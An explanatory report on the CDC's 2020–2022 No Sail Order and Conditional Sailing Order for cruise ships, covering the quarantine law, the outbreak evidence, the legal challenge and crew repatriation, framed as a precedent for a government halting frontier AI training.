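# The CDC No Sail Order: the emergency shutdown of the US cruise industry and the comparison with halting frontier AI

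## Cruise ships, quarantine law and the course of events

On 14 March 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered cruise ships in US waters to stop operating because COVID-19 was spreading on board. The agency extended this No Sail Order three times, to 31 October 2020, and then let ships return in stages under a permit system called the Conditional Sailing Order. A federal judge blocked the permit system in Florida in June 2021. Before March 2020 the CDC had only stopped individual ships, and the 1944 quarantine provision it used does not mention cruise lines. The episode therefore tests how broadly an old, general emergency power can be applied. It also bears on whether a government could order the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to stop training them.

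### The industry in 2020

Cruise lines carried 29.7 million passengers worldwide in 2019, just over half of them North American, according to the *2019 Global Market Report* of the Cruise Lines International Association (CLIA), the industry's trade group. Three companies took most of the global cruise revenue in 2018, with Carnival at 39.4%, Royal Caribbean at 20.2% and Norwegian at 12.6%, according to Business Insider's *Carnival, Royal Caribbean, and Norwegian Cruise Line are in a fierce battle*. The brand names on the ships hide this concentration because each group owns several lines. The industry has remained concentrated. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Market Share of Main Cruise Lines, 2026* puts the same three groups and a fourth, MSC, at 78.9% of world capacity.

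A government that wanted to stop cruises thus had few parties to deal with. The industry could also suspend them on its own. CLIA's members announced a voluntary suspension one day before the CDC issued its order, and they made up 95% of the industry, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *State of Florida v. Xavier Becerra* (2021), the case over the permit system.

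The major cruise lines have their headquarters in the United States, with the largest workforce in Miami, but most are legally domiciled abroad. Almost every oceangoing cruise ship that calls at a US port is also registered abroad, typically in Panama, Bermuda, Malta, the Bahamas or the Marshall Islands. These "open registries" charge lower fees and taxes and let a company hire its crew anywhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and the Cruise Ship Industry*; many sailors and hotel staff come from the Philippines. Companies can also avoid US taxes this way (Michigan Public, 2020). At the end of March 2020, the Coast Guard told ships to be ready to send severely ill passengers to the country of registry. For most of the ships off South Florida, that was the Bahamas, where people were still recovering from the previous year's hurricanes (Fortune, 2020).

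These foreign ships were tied to the United States by their customers and their home ports, especially those in Florida. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 3,000 cruise ship calls in Florida in 2018, against nearly 2,000 in Alaska and just over 500 in California. The Ponte Vedra Recorder's *Cruising past COVID-19 pandemic* cites a CLIA figure that gives Florida 48% of all passenger and crew visits in the country, or 11.5 million. In the Federal Maritime Commission's *Fact Finding 30 Interim Report Highlights Economic Impacts to Florida*, Commissioner Louis Sola said that the state's hotels, restaurants, taxis and museums also depended on cruises, as did its cargo trade, because a good part of what Florida ships to Caribbean ports supplies the cruise trade there. This dependence helps explain why Florida was the state that sued.

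Under the Passenger Vessel Services Act of 1886, only ships wholly owned by US citizens and federally certified for domestic trade may carry passengers from one US port to another. U.S. Customs and Border Protection applies the ban even when the ship travels "via a foreign port". Hardly any cruise ships qualify, so they usually make round trips from a US port with a foreign stop, such as the Bahamas for a ship from Miami or Canada for a ship from Seattle to Alaska. When Canada closed its waters during the pandemic, the Alaska route became unlawful for foreign ships because a cruise to Alaska without the Canadian stop counts as a domestic trip, as a speaker explained in the Congressional Record (2021). Congress had to pass a temporary waiver, which lasted until Canada lifted its ban, according to gCaptain's *Alaska Cruises Set to Resume as Congress Passes Bill*.

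Because of the Act, cruise itineraries have to include a foreign port, so nearly every cruise ship that returns to Miami or Seattle arrives from abroad and falls under the CDC's rules on foreign quarantine.

### The quarantine power

Those rules rest on Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which Congress passed in 1944 and which is now part of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. The first sentence of its opening subsection authorizes the Surgeon General to "make and enforce such regulations as in his judgment are necessary" to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or passing from state to state. The second lists ways to carry out those regulations: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". The main dispute in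 court was whether this list limits the broad grant in the first sentence.

In 1966 this power passed from the Surgeon General to the head of what is now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department. The CDC director exercises it under the department's regulations, and the CDC issued the cruise orders under three of those regulations.

The regulation 42 CFR 70.2, in the *Interstate Quarantine* part of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the spread of disease within the country. If the CDC director finds that a state's measures are insufficient to keep a disease from reaching other states, the director may take whatever steps he or she "deems reasonably necessary". The regulation lists examples of these steps, repeating the statute's list almost word for word.

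Under 42 CFR 71.32(b), which covers ships and other carriers arriving from abroad, the CDC director needs only "reason to believe" that a carrier "is or may be infected or contaminated" to require detention, disinfection, fumigation or "other related measures".

The third regulation, 42 CFR 71.31(b), allows the director to detain a carrier until it has completed the necessary health measures, or to grant it "controlled free pratique". Free pratique is an old maritime term for permission to enter a port, land people and begin operations, and the controlled kind attaches health conditions to that permission. A ship's master once asked for pratique by flying a yellow flag, which declared the ship free of contagion, according to *All Hands on Deck* (Misrahi, 2023), the fullest legal history of the episode. James Misrahi is an HHS lawyer who works for the CDC, and he writes from the agency's side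 of the dispute. He notes that a port that refused pratique historically did not hold the ship, which was free to sail on to a foreign port. The CDC later relied on that distinction when it denied that it had detained any company's fleet.

The CDC's March order, *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation* (2020), cited the first two of these regulations. The agency added the rule on pratique only when it extended the order.

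Breaking quarantine rules is a crime. The statute sets a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both, and a ship that leaves a quarantine anchorage without permission can forfeit up to $5,000. The CDC's *Foreign Quarantine* regulations set much larger fines. An individual faces a fine of up to $100,000, or $250,000 if the violation results in a death, and can also be jailed. An organization faces up to $200,000 per event, or $500,000 if the violation results in a death.

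The CDC has no fleet to stop ships, and in practice it depends on the Coast Guard. Section 365 of the same Act (*Quarantine duties of consular and other officers* in the U.S. Code) makes it "the duty" of customs and Coast Guard officers to help enforce quarantine rules. These services already met every arriving cruise ship. A ship must report to the Coast Guard four days before it reaches a US harbour. The Coast Guard checks safety, security and pollution, customs officers screen the passengers, and the CDC handles sanitation.

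### No sail orders before 2020

Before the No Sail Order, the CDC's sanitation work on cruise ships, which began in the early 1970s, had mostly concerned stomach illness. Under its Vessel Sanitation Program, inspectors board each ship unannounced twice a year and grade it against a published manual. A ship that fails may still sail. Inspectors recommend against sailing only if they find an imminent risk to health: unsafe drinking water, food at the wrong temperature, equipment that the crew cannot properly clean, badly handled waste, or an outbreak that threatens the passengers about to board.

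Before the pandemic, a no sail order applied to one ship and was based on what inspectors had seen on that ship. It was usually a recommendation, which operators seldom refused to follow. Misrahi reports that such orders were rare and that the CDC had last issued one in 2001. On 9 March 2020 the agency issued a single-ship order for the Grand Princess, and it briefly did the same for three other ships that had taken on some of its crew. On 14 March it stopped requiring a finding against the particular ship.

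### Terms from the court case

Florida sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A few legal terms were central to the case.

- Standing is a plaintiff's right to sue, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's act causes and that a court could remedy.
- A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops a measure while the case is pending, on the basis of likely success and not of a final ruling.
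- A stay pending appeal suspends a lower court's order until a higher court has considered it.
- Notice and comment is the procedure by which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and answers them; an agency may skip it for "good cause", such as an emergency.
- Arbitrary and capricious is the standard under which a court sets aside agency action that the agency has not reasonably explained.
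- The major questions doctrine is the principle that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for measures of vast economic or political significance.
- The nondelegation doctrine is the principle that Congress may not hand an agency lawmaking power without a standard to guide it.

### Timeline

Misrahi's history supplies most of the dates below.

- February 2020: The Diamond Princess, in quarantine at Yokohama in Japan, has the largest cluster of COVID-19 cases outside China, and the US government flies about 329 American passengers home.
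- 4 March 2020: Officials in California report the death of a passenger who had sailed on the Grand Princess.
- 9 March 2020: The CDC places the Grand Princess under a no sail order of its own.
- 13 March 2020: CLIA's members announce that they will suspend cruises from US ports for 30 days.
- 14 March 2020: The CDC issues the No Sail Order, also for 30 days.
- 29 March 2020: The Coast Guard district that covers Florida tells cruise ships to remain at sea, if need be indefinitely.
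- 15 April 2020: The CDC extends the No Sail Order for up to 100 days and requires operators to submit plans for dealing with COVID-19 on board.
- 19 June 2020: CLIA's members prolong their own suspension to 15 September.
- 16 July 2020: The CDC extends the No Sail Order a second time, to 30 September.
- 21 July 2020: The CDC publishes a request for information on how cruises might resume, which draws nearly 13,000 comments.
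- 5 August 2020: CLIA's members prolong their suspension again, to 31 October.
- 21 September 2020: The Healthy Sail Panel, a group of experts that Royal Caribbean and Norwegian had convened, completes its recommendations.
- 30 September 2020: The CDC extends the No Sail Order for the last time, to 31 October. (This is the district court's date; Misrahi gives 1 October.)
- 30 October 2020: The CDC issues the Conditional Sailing Order, with four phases that lead from crew testing to restricted passenger voyages.
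- 11 December 2020: The US Food and Drug Administration authorizes the first COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use.
- 2 April 2021: The CDC publishes instructions for the agreements that operators must make with ports, hospitals and providers of housing.
- 8 April 2021: Florida sues the CDC.
- 28 April 2021: The CDC commits itself to passenger cruises by mid-summer and lets ships with high vaccination rates skip the simulated voyage, a trial cruise with volunteers.
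- 3 May 2021: Florida's governor signs a law that forbids cruise lines to demand proof of vaccination.
- 5 May 2021: The CDC publishes its instructions for simulated voyages and for the Conditional Sailing Certificate, the permit to carry paying passengers.
- 24 May 2021: The Alaska Tourism Restoration Act exempts ships with that certificate from the Passenger Vessel Services Act on the Alaska route.
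- 18 June 2021: The district court grants Florida a preliminary injunction, to take effect on 18 July.
- 20 June 2021: The first simulated voyage begins.
- 26 June 2021: Royal Caribbean Group runs the first cruise with paying passengers in US waters since the start of the pandemic.
- 17 July 2021: The federal appeals court for the region, the Eleventh Circuit, stays the injunction.
- 23 July 2021: The Eleventh Circuit reverses itself without explanation, and the Conditional Sailing Order becomes a set of non-binding recommendations in Florida.
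- 26 July 2021: By this date every operator with ships sailing from Florida has told the CDC that it will follow the order voluntarily.
- 25 October 2021: The CDC extends the order outside Florida to 15 January 2022.
- 15 January 2022: The order lapses and a voluntary programme replaces it.
- 18 January 2022: The CDC's appeal ends by voluntary dismissal.
- 15 February 2022: The district court closes the case after Florida withdraws it, so no court ever gives a final ruling.
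- 18 February 2022: By the CDC's deadline all the major cruise lines, with 110 ships, have joined the voluntary programme.
- 18 July 2022: The CDC ends the programme.

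## Why the CDC treated cruise ships as a special danger

The CDC treated cruise ships differently from other gathering places because it believed that the virus spread faster on ships and that the country could not cope with many more outbreaks like those it had already seen on them. It based both beliefs mainly on the outbreaks aboard the Diamond Princess and the Grand Princess. The evidence that ship outbreaks strained public services has held up better than the evidence that the virus spread exceptionally fast on board.

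### The Diamond Princess and the Grand Princess

The Diamond Princess left Yokohama on 20 January 2020 with about 3,700 people on board. A passenger with symptoms got off in Hong Kong five days later and tested positive. By the time the ship returned to Japan on 3 February, it had made six stops in three countries. The Japanese authorities quarantined it, and on 5 February they confined the passengers to their cabins while the crew kept working.

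*Public Health Responses to COVID-19 Outbreaks on Cruise Ships* (Moriarty, Plucinski and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by CDC staff, gives the fullest early account. Of the 3,711 passengers and crew on the Diamond Princess, 712 (19%) tested positive, 37 needed intensive care and nine died. Almost half of the 712 (46.5%) had no symptoms when tested. Some of them fell ill later, and an estimated 17.9% of those infected never developed symptoms, based on statistical models. The higher figure mattered more for a cruise line, because a crew that isolated only people with symptoms would have missed nearly half of the known cases.

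On the Grand Princess, the virus passed from one cruise to the next. The ship returned to San Francisco from Mexico on 21 February and left the same day with 68 of the same passengers and most of its 1,111 crew. After a California clinician reported two patients from the Mexico cruise, a team flew to the ship by helicopter and tested 45 people with respiratory symptoms. Twenty-one had the virus, including 19 crew members. Moriarty and colleagues concluded that crew members had probably caught it on the first voyage and infected passengers on the second. Five of the crew had meanwhile moved to three other ships carrying a total of 13,317 passengers, but all five tested negative.

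When the study came out on 23 March, the two ships accounted for more than 800 cases and 10 deaths. The toll later rose, and CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation; Second Modification and Extension* (2020), from July, reports 159 cases and eight deaths for the Grand Princess alone. Moriarty and colleagues also found that returning cruise travellers made up about 17% of all US cases reported between 3 February and 13 March. That share probably overstates the role of cruises, because officials were seeking out and testing cruise passengers when few other Americans could get a test.

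The CDC had less evidence than this when it issued the order on 14 March. It knew of more than 700 infections and at least six deaths on the Diamond Princess, 30 positive tests so far from the Grand Princess's second voyage, and a Nile cruise on which 45 of 171 people had caught the virus. It inferred the rest from how cruises work. Passengers meet many people a day at buffets, shows and excursions, and they sleep in small cabins. Crew members eat and sleep in crowded quarters and stay aboard from one cruise to the next. Many passengers are old, and the CDC counted 1,200 people over 70 on the Grand Princess's second voyage. Passengers all go home when the cruise ends, and those on the Grand Princess's first voyage had come from more than 30 states and 25 countries.

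### The reproduction number of 14.8

In July the CDC added an estimate that it had not used in March. Rocklöv, Sjödin and Wilder-Smith (2020), in *COVID-19 outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship*, had estimated that the basic reproduction number (R0) on board was 14.8. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is still susceptible. They used 3.7 for Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began.

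Their model sorts the people on board into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or removed. The number of new infections per day is

β × I × S/N

where I is the number of infectious people, S the number still susceptible, N everyone on board, and β the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if all the others were susceptible. Rocklöv and colleagues assumed that a single passenger brought the virus aboard on 21 January, that the incubation period was five days and that people stayed infectious for ten. They then looked for the β that made the model's running total of cases match the reported one. The best fit was 1.48 a day, which gives

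R0 = β × infectious period = 1.48 × 10 = 14.8.

Rocklöv and colleagues also used the model to estimate the effect of quarantine. The model fitted best if confinement cut β by 70%, to about 0.44, from 3 February, and if moving patients to hospital shortened their infectious time on board from ten days to four. Multiplying the reduced β by four days gives a reproduction number of 1.78, which is above one, so the outbreak could still have kept growing. The model predicts 613 cases by 19 February with both measures, close to the 619 that Japan had reported, and 2,920 cases, or 79% of everyone on board, without them. Rocklöv and colleagues therefore estimated that the measures prevented 2,307 infections.

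The estimate depends heavily on the dates of test results, which don't reliably show when people were infected. Japan at first tested only people with symptoms and their close contacts, and widened the testing later, so reported cases may have risen faster than infections. Rocklöv and colleagues acknowledged this problem and also warned that their estimate would have been lower if a second passenger had been infected at the start. That is now less of a concern, because *Estimating epidemic dynamics with genomic and time series data*, a later reanalysis, suggests that the outbreak began with a single introduction.

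Other modellers got much lower estimates from the same ship. *Systematic Review on Outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2 on Cruise, Navy and Cargo Ships* lists one of about 11 by Mizumoto and Chowell and one of 2.28 by Zhang and colleagues. The main estimates in *Taking account of asymptomatic infections* run from about 3.2 to 4.4. Wuhan's 3.7 falls within this range, so the modelling as a whole does not establish that the virus spread faster on the ship than in the city. Rocklöv and colleagues tried 3.7 in their model and found it too low to explain the growth in cases, but that test relies on the same reporting dates.

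They explained the high figure by crowding. By their rough calculation, the ship held about 24,400 people per square kilometre, compared with 6,000 in urban Wuhan. R0 was also about four times higher on the ship. The match is weak evidence for this explanation, because they divided the ship's population by the floor area of its decks and Wuhan's by its land area.

In July the CDC wrote, without mentioning these doubts, that the study had "demonstrated" the figure of 14.8 and that each case on board had therefore infected about 15 other people. If all 712 cases had done so, there would have been more than 10,000 infections on a ship carrying 3,711 people. The figure can describe only the first few cases, before the quarantine and while most people on board could still be infected.

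Researchers agree more on when the infections happened. Nishiura (2020), in *Backcalculating the Incidence of Infection with COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess*, worked backwards from 199 confirmed cases and found that infections peaked between 2 and 4 February. He estimated that from 5 February, when the quarantine began, there were very few new infections among passengers who had not been in close contact with a case. Infections among the crew, however, peaked after the quarantine had started. *Use of US Public Health Travel Restrictions during COVID-19 Outbreak* explains that the crew lived in communal quarters with few single rooms and had to keep the ship running.

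Quarantine on board came too late for most of those who caught the virus, and it protected the crew badly. The alternative was to evacuate everyone early. Rocklöv and colleagues estimated that an evacuation on 3 February would have brought 76 people with undetected infections ashore, compared with 246 on 19 February. But an early evacuation requires somewhere on land to house several thousand people.

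### Federal quarantine and its limits

About 2,000 passengers from the Grand Princess went into federal quarantine or isolation in March, Misrahi reports, soon after the government had brought home the American passengers of the Diamond Princess and some 800 people from the Chinese province of Hubei. Together, these were the largest repatriation and quarantine operation in US history.

The federal government no longer runs public hospitals that could serve as quarantine stations, so it housed people who had been exposed to the virus on military bases, using four for the Grand Princess alone. Infected people who were not very ill went to hotels, and the rest went to hospitals. Officials had to arrange food, laundry, prescriptions, translation and counselling. By law, the CDC also had to give each person a written order within 72 hours and reassess that order within another 72. When a small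 group of Grand Princess passengers asked for a review, the agency had to appoint a medical reviewer, find lawyers for those who could not afford one, and hold remote hearings with a full transcript.

Local communities could also refuse to take in people from cruise ships. Officials in Costa Mesa, California, obtained a temporary restraining order blocking a federal plan to house people from the Diamond Princess in an empty state-owned facility, so the government had to look elsewhere.

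The CDC concluded that federal quarantine was neither scalable nor sustainable. The Grand Princess alone had filled about 2,000 quarantine places, and if the five crew members who changed ships had carried the virus, the passengers they exposed could have needed more than six times as many. By July the CDC had also sent health departments 27 notifications about more than 11,000 cruise passengers whose contacts with the virus needed tracing, and it estimated that it had worked 38,000 hours on the cruise ship response since 14 March.

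Whether the reproduction number was 3 or 15, a single infected passenger could leave thousands of exposed people waiting at a port, with the public paying for their care when hospitals were short of masks, tests and beds. This argument for forbidding cruises weakened once cruise lines could book their own hospital beds and quarantine housing, as the CDC required from October 2020. The lack of public capacity was then a reason to set conditions for sailing rather than forbid it.

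### The count of cases on ships

The CDC's *Third Modification and Extension of No Sail Order* (2020) gives a much larger total of 3,689 cases and 41 deaths on cruise ships between 1 March and 28 September. It also reports 102 outbreaks, affecting "more than 82%" of the ships in US jurisdiction. That percentage is 102 outbreaks divided by 124 ships, so it is accurate only if no ship had more than one outbreak.

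Most of the 3,689 were probably not confirmed cases of COVID-19. The total includes "COVID-like illness", which covers pneumonia and flu-like illness but also a cough, sore throat or runny nose without fever. The CDC published a breakdown only in July, when the total of 2,973 consisted of 958 confirmed cases and 2,015 suspected or probable ones. By late September the total had risen by 716, but the crew surveillance reports for that period show only 13 more positive tests out of about 1,500. Much of the increase must have been unconfirmed illness or late reports of earlier cases.

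The CDC had a fair reason to count this way, since few ships could test routinely and many infections cause no symptoms. Four Royal Caribbean ships had reported no cases or suspicious illness for at least 28 days. When their crews went ashore in countries that required a test, 55 crew members tested positive. The total may therefore miss some infections as well as include some colds.

The count of cases on ships shows that the virus reached most of the fleet and stayed there after the passengers had left. It can't show how risky a cruise was compared with a week on land, because it doesn't include how many people were on board or for how long. By late September the country had more than 7 million cases, of which ships accounted for about one in 2,000. Passenger cruises had stopped in March, so that share doesn't measure how many cases they would have added had they continued.

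### Ships compared with hotels, airlines and casinos

The CDC shut no other industry in this way. Many states closed or restricted businesses in the spring of 2020, but hotels, airlines and casinos faced no federal order to stop operating. The judge who blocked the permit system in June 2021 counted this against the agency. In his order, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he listed airlines, railroads, hotels, casinos, sports venues, buses and subways as "similarly situated industries" for which the CDC had issued only recommendations and guidelines.

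The CDC's view hardened between March and July. In March it wrote that ships spread the virus "like other close-contact environments", and named nursing homes and cinemas as smaller places where disease could also spread. By July it held that ships posed a greater risk "than other settings". CDC's *Framework for Conditional Sailing and Initial Phase COVID-19 Testing Requirements* (2020) kept the claim but limited it to ships without protective measures.

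The CDC's evidence was the figure of 14.8, a study of a Navy ship, and 149 infections among 589 people who had toured the Nile. None of it came from hotels, airlines or casinos. The CDC made one direct comparison with another industry, noting that cruises had produced more contacts to trace than all flights since the start of the pandemic. That comparison measures the workload for health departments rather than the risk per traveller.

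Some of the CDC's other arguments apply equally to venues on land. In March it pointed to shared surfaces such as playing cards and slot machine levers, but a casino has more of these. In October it argued that passengers could not judge their own risk because infected people often show no symptoms, but restaurant guests cannot judge theirs either.

The stronger reason for treating cruise ships differently from planes and casinos is that people live on them. A flight lasts hours and a gambler can go home at night, but cruise passengers eat, sleep and socialize among the same few thousand people for days. The crew do too, and they stay on for the next group of passengers. Reducing the number of people on board did not solve the problem. On the Disney Wonder, an outbreak among the crew lasted ten weeks. In Norway, where cruises resumed in the summer of 2020, 41 crew members and 21 passengers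 of the MS Roald Amundsen caught the virus over two voyages at reduced capacity, although the ship's operator admitted that it had broken its own safety rules.

Cruise ships keep vulnerable people together for long periods, as nursing homes do, and then send them home to many states, as airlines do on a wider scale. When an outbreak is discovered, everyone who has been exposed arrives at one port on the same day. The port city may then have to find beds for 3,000 people, which it would not have to do for a sick hotel guest.

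## What the No Sail Order prohibited and what happened to the crews

In March 2020, the CDC's No Sail Order banned cruises by the few operators that had not already stopped. From April, it also regulated how companies looked after the tens of thousands of crew members still living on ships without passengers. Dealing with the crews took far longer than stopping the cruises.

### The order of 14 March

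The order, printed in the Federal Register (2020), covered commercial passenger ships in US waters that could carry at least 250 people, including crew, and whose itineraries included a night or a full day on board. It did not cover day-trip boats, cargo ships, government vessels, or ships providing only essential services such as medical care.

The CDC said it set the threshold because people are hard to keep apart on a crowded ship, but its own evidence supported a lower limit. Besides the Nile cruise with 171 people on board, it cited outbreaks on six similar ships with about 100 passengers each, and concluded that ships of moderate size also carried a substantial risk. A ship with room for only that many people could have kept sailing in US waters. Other governments chose different limits, which the CDC listed in July. Canada first barred ships with room for 500 or more people, and later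 barred ships with overnight accommodation that carried more than 100. Australia's limit was 100 passengers.

The order had eight clauses:

1. Operators could land passengers and crew only as the Coast Guard directed.
2. They could not take crew members back on board without the Coast Guard's approval.
3. They could not take on new passengers or crew without approval from the Coast Guard or another federal authority.
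4. They could not start or continue operations without the Coast Guard's approval. "Operations" included changing berths, moving to anchor and discharging waste.
5. In port, they had to take the health precautions that CDC staff required.
6. They had to obey federal public health instructions, which could mean handing over passenger lists and logs or collecting samples for testing.
7. Officials could still board the ship, and it could take on supplies under supervision.
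8. The ship could still do whatever was necessary to stay seaworthy and keep the harbour safe.

The Coast Guard could make exceptions to any of the prohibitions, but it had to consult the CDC. It needed this discretion because an idle ship still has to dock, get rid of waste and send sick people ashore.

The CDC director based the order on two findings. Under 42 CFR 71.32(b), he found reason to believe that cruise ships "are or may become infected or contaminated". The regulation uses "may be", so "may become" extended it to ships that were not yet infected or contaminated. The CDC returned to the regulation's wording in April. Under 42 CFR 70.2, the director found that state and local measures were inadequate to stop the disease from spreading between states. He argued that a pandemic is by nature an interstate and international problem, and did not discuss what any particular state had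 done.

The March order mentioned no penalties and relied on the Coast Guard's duty to help enforce quarantine rules. The published text also gave no end date, although it referred to a "period described below". The CDC's first extension, printed in the Federal Register (2020) of 15 April, gave 13 April as the original order's expiry date and cited the criminal provisions that would apply from then on. It also said the order overrode conflicting state law, including where federal officials allowed a ship to dock or land people. Florida had been debating at the end of March whether to let in the Zaandam, a Holland America ship with sick people on board.

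The March order exempted any ship whose operator voluntarily suspended cruises for the same period. The CDC praised CLIA's members for doing so and wrote that the order was meant for lines that had not. CLIA's members made up nearly the whole industry, and other lines had already joined the suspension, so the order at first bound very few companies.

### The three extensions

The first extension changed the order the most. It ended the exemption, so the order covered every large cruise ship in US waters, and it required companies to plan and pay for the care of their crews. In July the CDC also applied the order to ships abroad whose operators intended to bring them back to US waters. The last extension, signed on 30 September, mainly kept the order in force for longer.

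| | First extension | Second extension | Third extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Signed 9 April, in force 15 April 2020 | 16 July 2020 | 30 September 2020 |
| Latest end | 24 July (100 days after publication) | 30 September | 31 October |
| Events that would end it sooner | The health secretary's emergency declaration expires, or the CDC director rescinds or changes the order | Same | Same |
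| Change in coverage | Adds lines that had suspended voluntarily | Adds ships abroad that intend to return while the order is in force | Confirms that voluntary suspension is no exemption; leaves out ships laid up since before 14 March |
| New duties | Response plan within seven days of signing; regular illness reports; private transport for crew going home | Virus tests for crew; compliance with a colour code for ships; compliance with CDC crew guidance even outside US waters | None |
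| Main reasons | Outbreaks among crews; medical evacuations; weak industry plans | Incomplete response plans; suspected breaches; continuing outbreaks | Outbreaks on ships that had resumed cruises abroad; limits of testing; time to assess the industry's safety measures |

The original order expired on 13 April and the extension took effect on 15 April, so formally there was no ban on 14 April. This made little practical difference because companies could not restart cruises in a day.

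### The White House and the October deadline

The CDC director, Robert Redfield, wanted the last extension to run to February 2021, but Vice President Mike Pence overruled him. Axios' *Scoop* (2020) reported this on 29 September, citing two people with direct knowledge of that day's coronavirus task force meeting. Pence, who chaired the meeting, told Redfield that the administration would follow a different plan. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *White House kills CDC plan to extend ban on cruise ships* (2020) attributes a similar account to an unnamed senior health official and gives the proposed end date as mid-February.

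Redfield later confirmed the dispute to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. He said he had argued for extending the ban until March 2021 because "human life was dependent on it", and that "the Vice President made the decision". The accounts differ on the month Redfield wanted the ban to end, but agree that he wanted it to last through the winter and that Pence refused.

Pence's motive is less clear. Public health officials complained privately to Axios that the decision was political, because cruises mattered to the economy of Florida, where the presidential race was close. A White House spokesman denied this, and another official said the task force had weighed health effects against economic ones. The Select Subcommittee wrote that the decision followed lobbying by the cruise industry and its allies. The subcommittee had a Democratic majority and was investigating a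 Republican administration, and the lobbying did not necessarily cause the decision just because it came first.

The administration's date, 31 October, was also when the industry's own suspension ended. The CDC's reasons for the extension fit a longer ban better. The agency wrote that it was too early to judge the safety measures cruise lines were developing and that it still had to review public comments on how cruises might resume, and one month was a short time for either. In October, Maloney (2020), who chaired the House subcommittee on the Coast Guard and maritime transport, asked the CDC for its records of the dispute.

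Redfield prevented the ban from ending without a replacement. He told the Select Subcommittee that he was prepared to resign or be fired over the Conditional Sailing Order.

### Who stopped the industry

On Friday 13 March, cruise companies announced one after another that they would stop sailing. Late in the day President Trump tweeted that cruise executives had agreed to a suspension from midnight, the Miami Herald reported. CLIA (2020) described its members as "voluntarily and temporarily suspending operations" from US ports for 30 days. Travelpress' *Cruise lines alter course* gives end dates ranging from 10 April for Carnival to 14 April for Holland America.

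There is a good case that the order only ratified what the industry had already done. It came a day later and exempted the companies that had stopped sailing. CLIA also extended its suspension in June, a month before the CDC's July extension, and again in August, eight weeks before the CDC's last extension. Both times the CDC endorsed CLIA's decision and said it was extending the order because some operators had not made the same commitment. By September several lines had gone further than either CLIA or the CDC. Holland America and Princess, for example, had cancelled cruises until 15 December.

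But the companies had acted only partly of their own accord in March. Federal agencies had been in talks with CLIA since early that month, and the State Department had advised US citizens against travelling by cruise ship. The president, not the industry, announced the midnight deadline. Many ports were also closing to cruise ships by then, and in July the CDC listed 15 countries and territories with restrictions, including Canada, Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands. Because nearly all cruises from US ports need a foreign stop, these closures would have reduced the possible routes even without a federal order.

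The order mattered more after the first 30 days. The companies' initial promises expired in mid-April, and Misrahi records no further suspension by CLIA until 19 June. In between, the extended order was the only industry-wide suspension. It also prevented any company from gaining customers by restarting before its rivals, which a voluntary suspension could not rule out.

Some operators restarted where they legally could. MSC resumed cruises in the Mediterranean in the summer of 2020, while it still could not carry passengers from US ports. In Alaska, UnCruise Adventures sailed with a 60-person ship, too small to fall under the order, and cancelled the rest of its voyages after a passenger tested positive. These cases suggest that some operators would have tried to resume cruises without the order, but they don't prove that the big companies would have sailed from Florida that summer, especially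 as CLIA's members had agreed to wait.

The industry suspended its own cruises in March under federal pressure, so the order changed little at first. From April, the CDC controlled when cruises could restart, a decision companies would otherwise have made themselves.

### Bringing the ships in

By mid-April operators had landed more than 250,000 passengers from over 120 ships, with help from federal, state and local authorities. Some of these ships were at sea when other countries closed their ports, and reached the United States with outbreaks on board. The Coral Princess had 29 confirmed cases, 107 suspected cases and five deaths. The Zaandam had 10 confirmed cases, 233 suspected cases and seven deaths. On 26 March rescuers took 11 crew members off two Costa ships, the Magica and the Favolosa, and brought them to a Miami hospital for critical care.

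The crews were harder to bring ashore. In the April extension, the CDC gave two counts of the crew still aboard. The first was more than 93,000 on 114 ships in or near US ports, and the second was about 79,800 on some 95 ships (50 around the East Coast and the Bahamas, 45 around the West and Gulf Coasts). The lower count covers ships "at sea", so it may leave out those in port. Many of the crew were hotel and hospitality staff, whom the idle ships did not need.

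CLIA's first plan, *On Course*, proposed that the industry manage all cases "without burden on the U.S. government" and be ready to do so within seven days. Companies would transport the sick, a contractor would arrange places to treat them, and five ships would temporarily house people in isolation. On 3 April CLIA produced a second plan, for the care of crews on idle ships. The CDC found that this plan did not explain how companies would treat the critically ill or send extra ships to separate the infected from the exposed. Misrahi writes that the resources CLIA had promised remained "notional".

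### Response plans and the journey home

The CDC therefore made planning compulsory. Under the April extension, a company that wanted to keep operating ships in US waters, even without passengers, had to put a response plan into effect. The plan had to cover 14 elements, including:

- temperature checks, illness reports and isolation on board
- enough staff and equipment, including ventilators, to give hospital-level care on the ship
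- a way to use other ships as hospitals, quarantine quarters or staff housing
- agreements with hospitals on shore and private transport for medical evacuations
- private transport to take crew members home, without commercial flights

Companies had to do all this without federal, state or local government resources. In effect, the CDC made the industry keep the promises in CLIA's first plan.

The plans took months to complete. By 29 April seven operators had submitted theirs, covering about 95% of the ships under the order, and all were incomplete. Some did not specify how much protective equipment or medicine a ship carried. Others left buffets and gyms open, did not isolate crew members with symptoms, or applied social distancing only while the ship was in US waters. The CDC set up a Maritime Unit of 30 specialists, who reviewed hundreds of documents from each company. Most plans needed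 two full rounds of review, and one needed seven. By 10 July only Bahamas Paradise Cruise Line, with a single ship in US waters, had a plan that met every requirement. By 6 September all five operators that still had ships in US waters had plans that met the requirements.

While it was still reviewing a company's plan, the CDC let the company send crew members home if its officials signed an attestation that they had met certain conditions. The company had to screen crew members for illness, give them face coverings, keep those with a known exposure apart from the others, use only private transport, and tell everyone to stay at home for 14 days after arrival. A false attestation was a federal crime, so the officials who signed bore the legal risk and the CDC did not have to supervise every departure.

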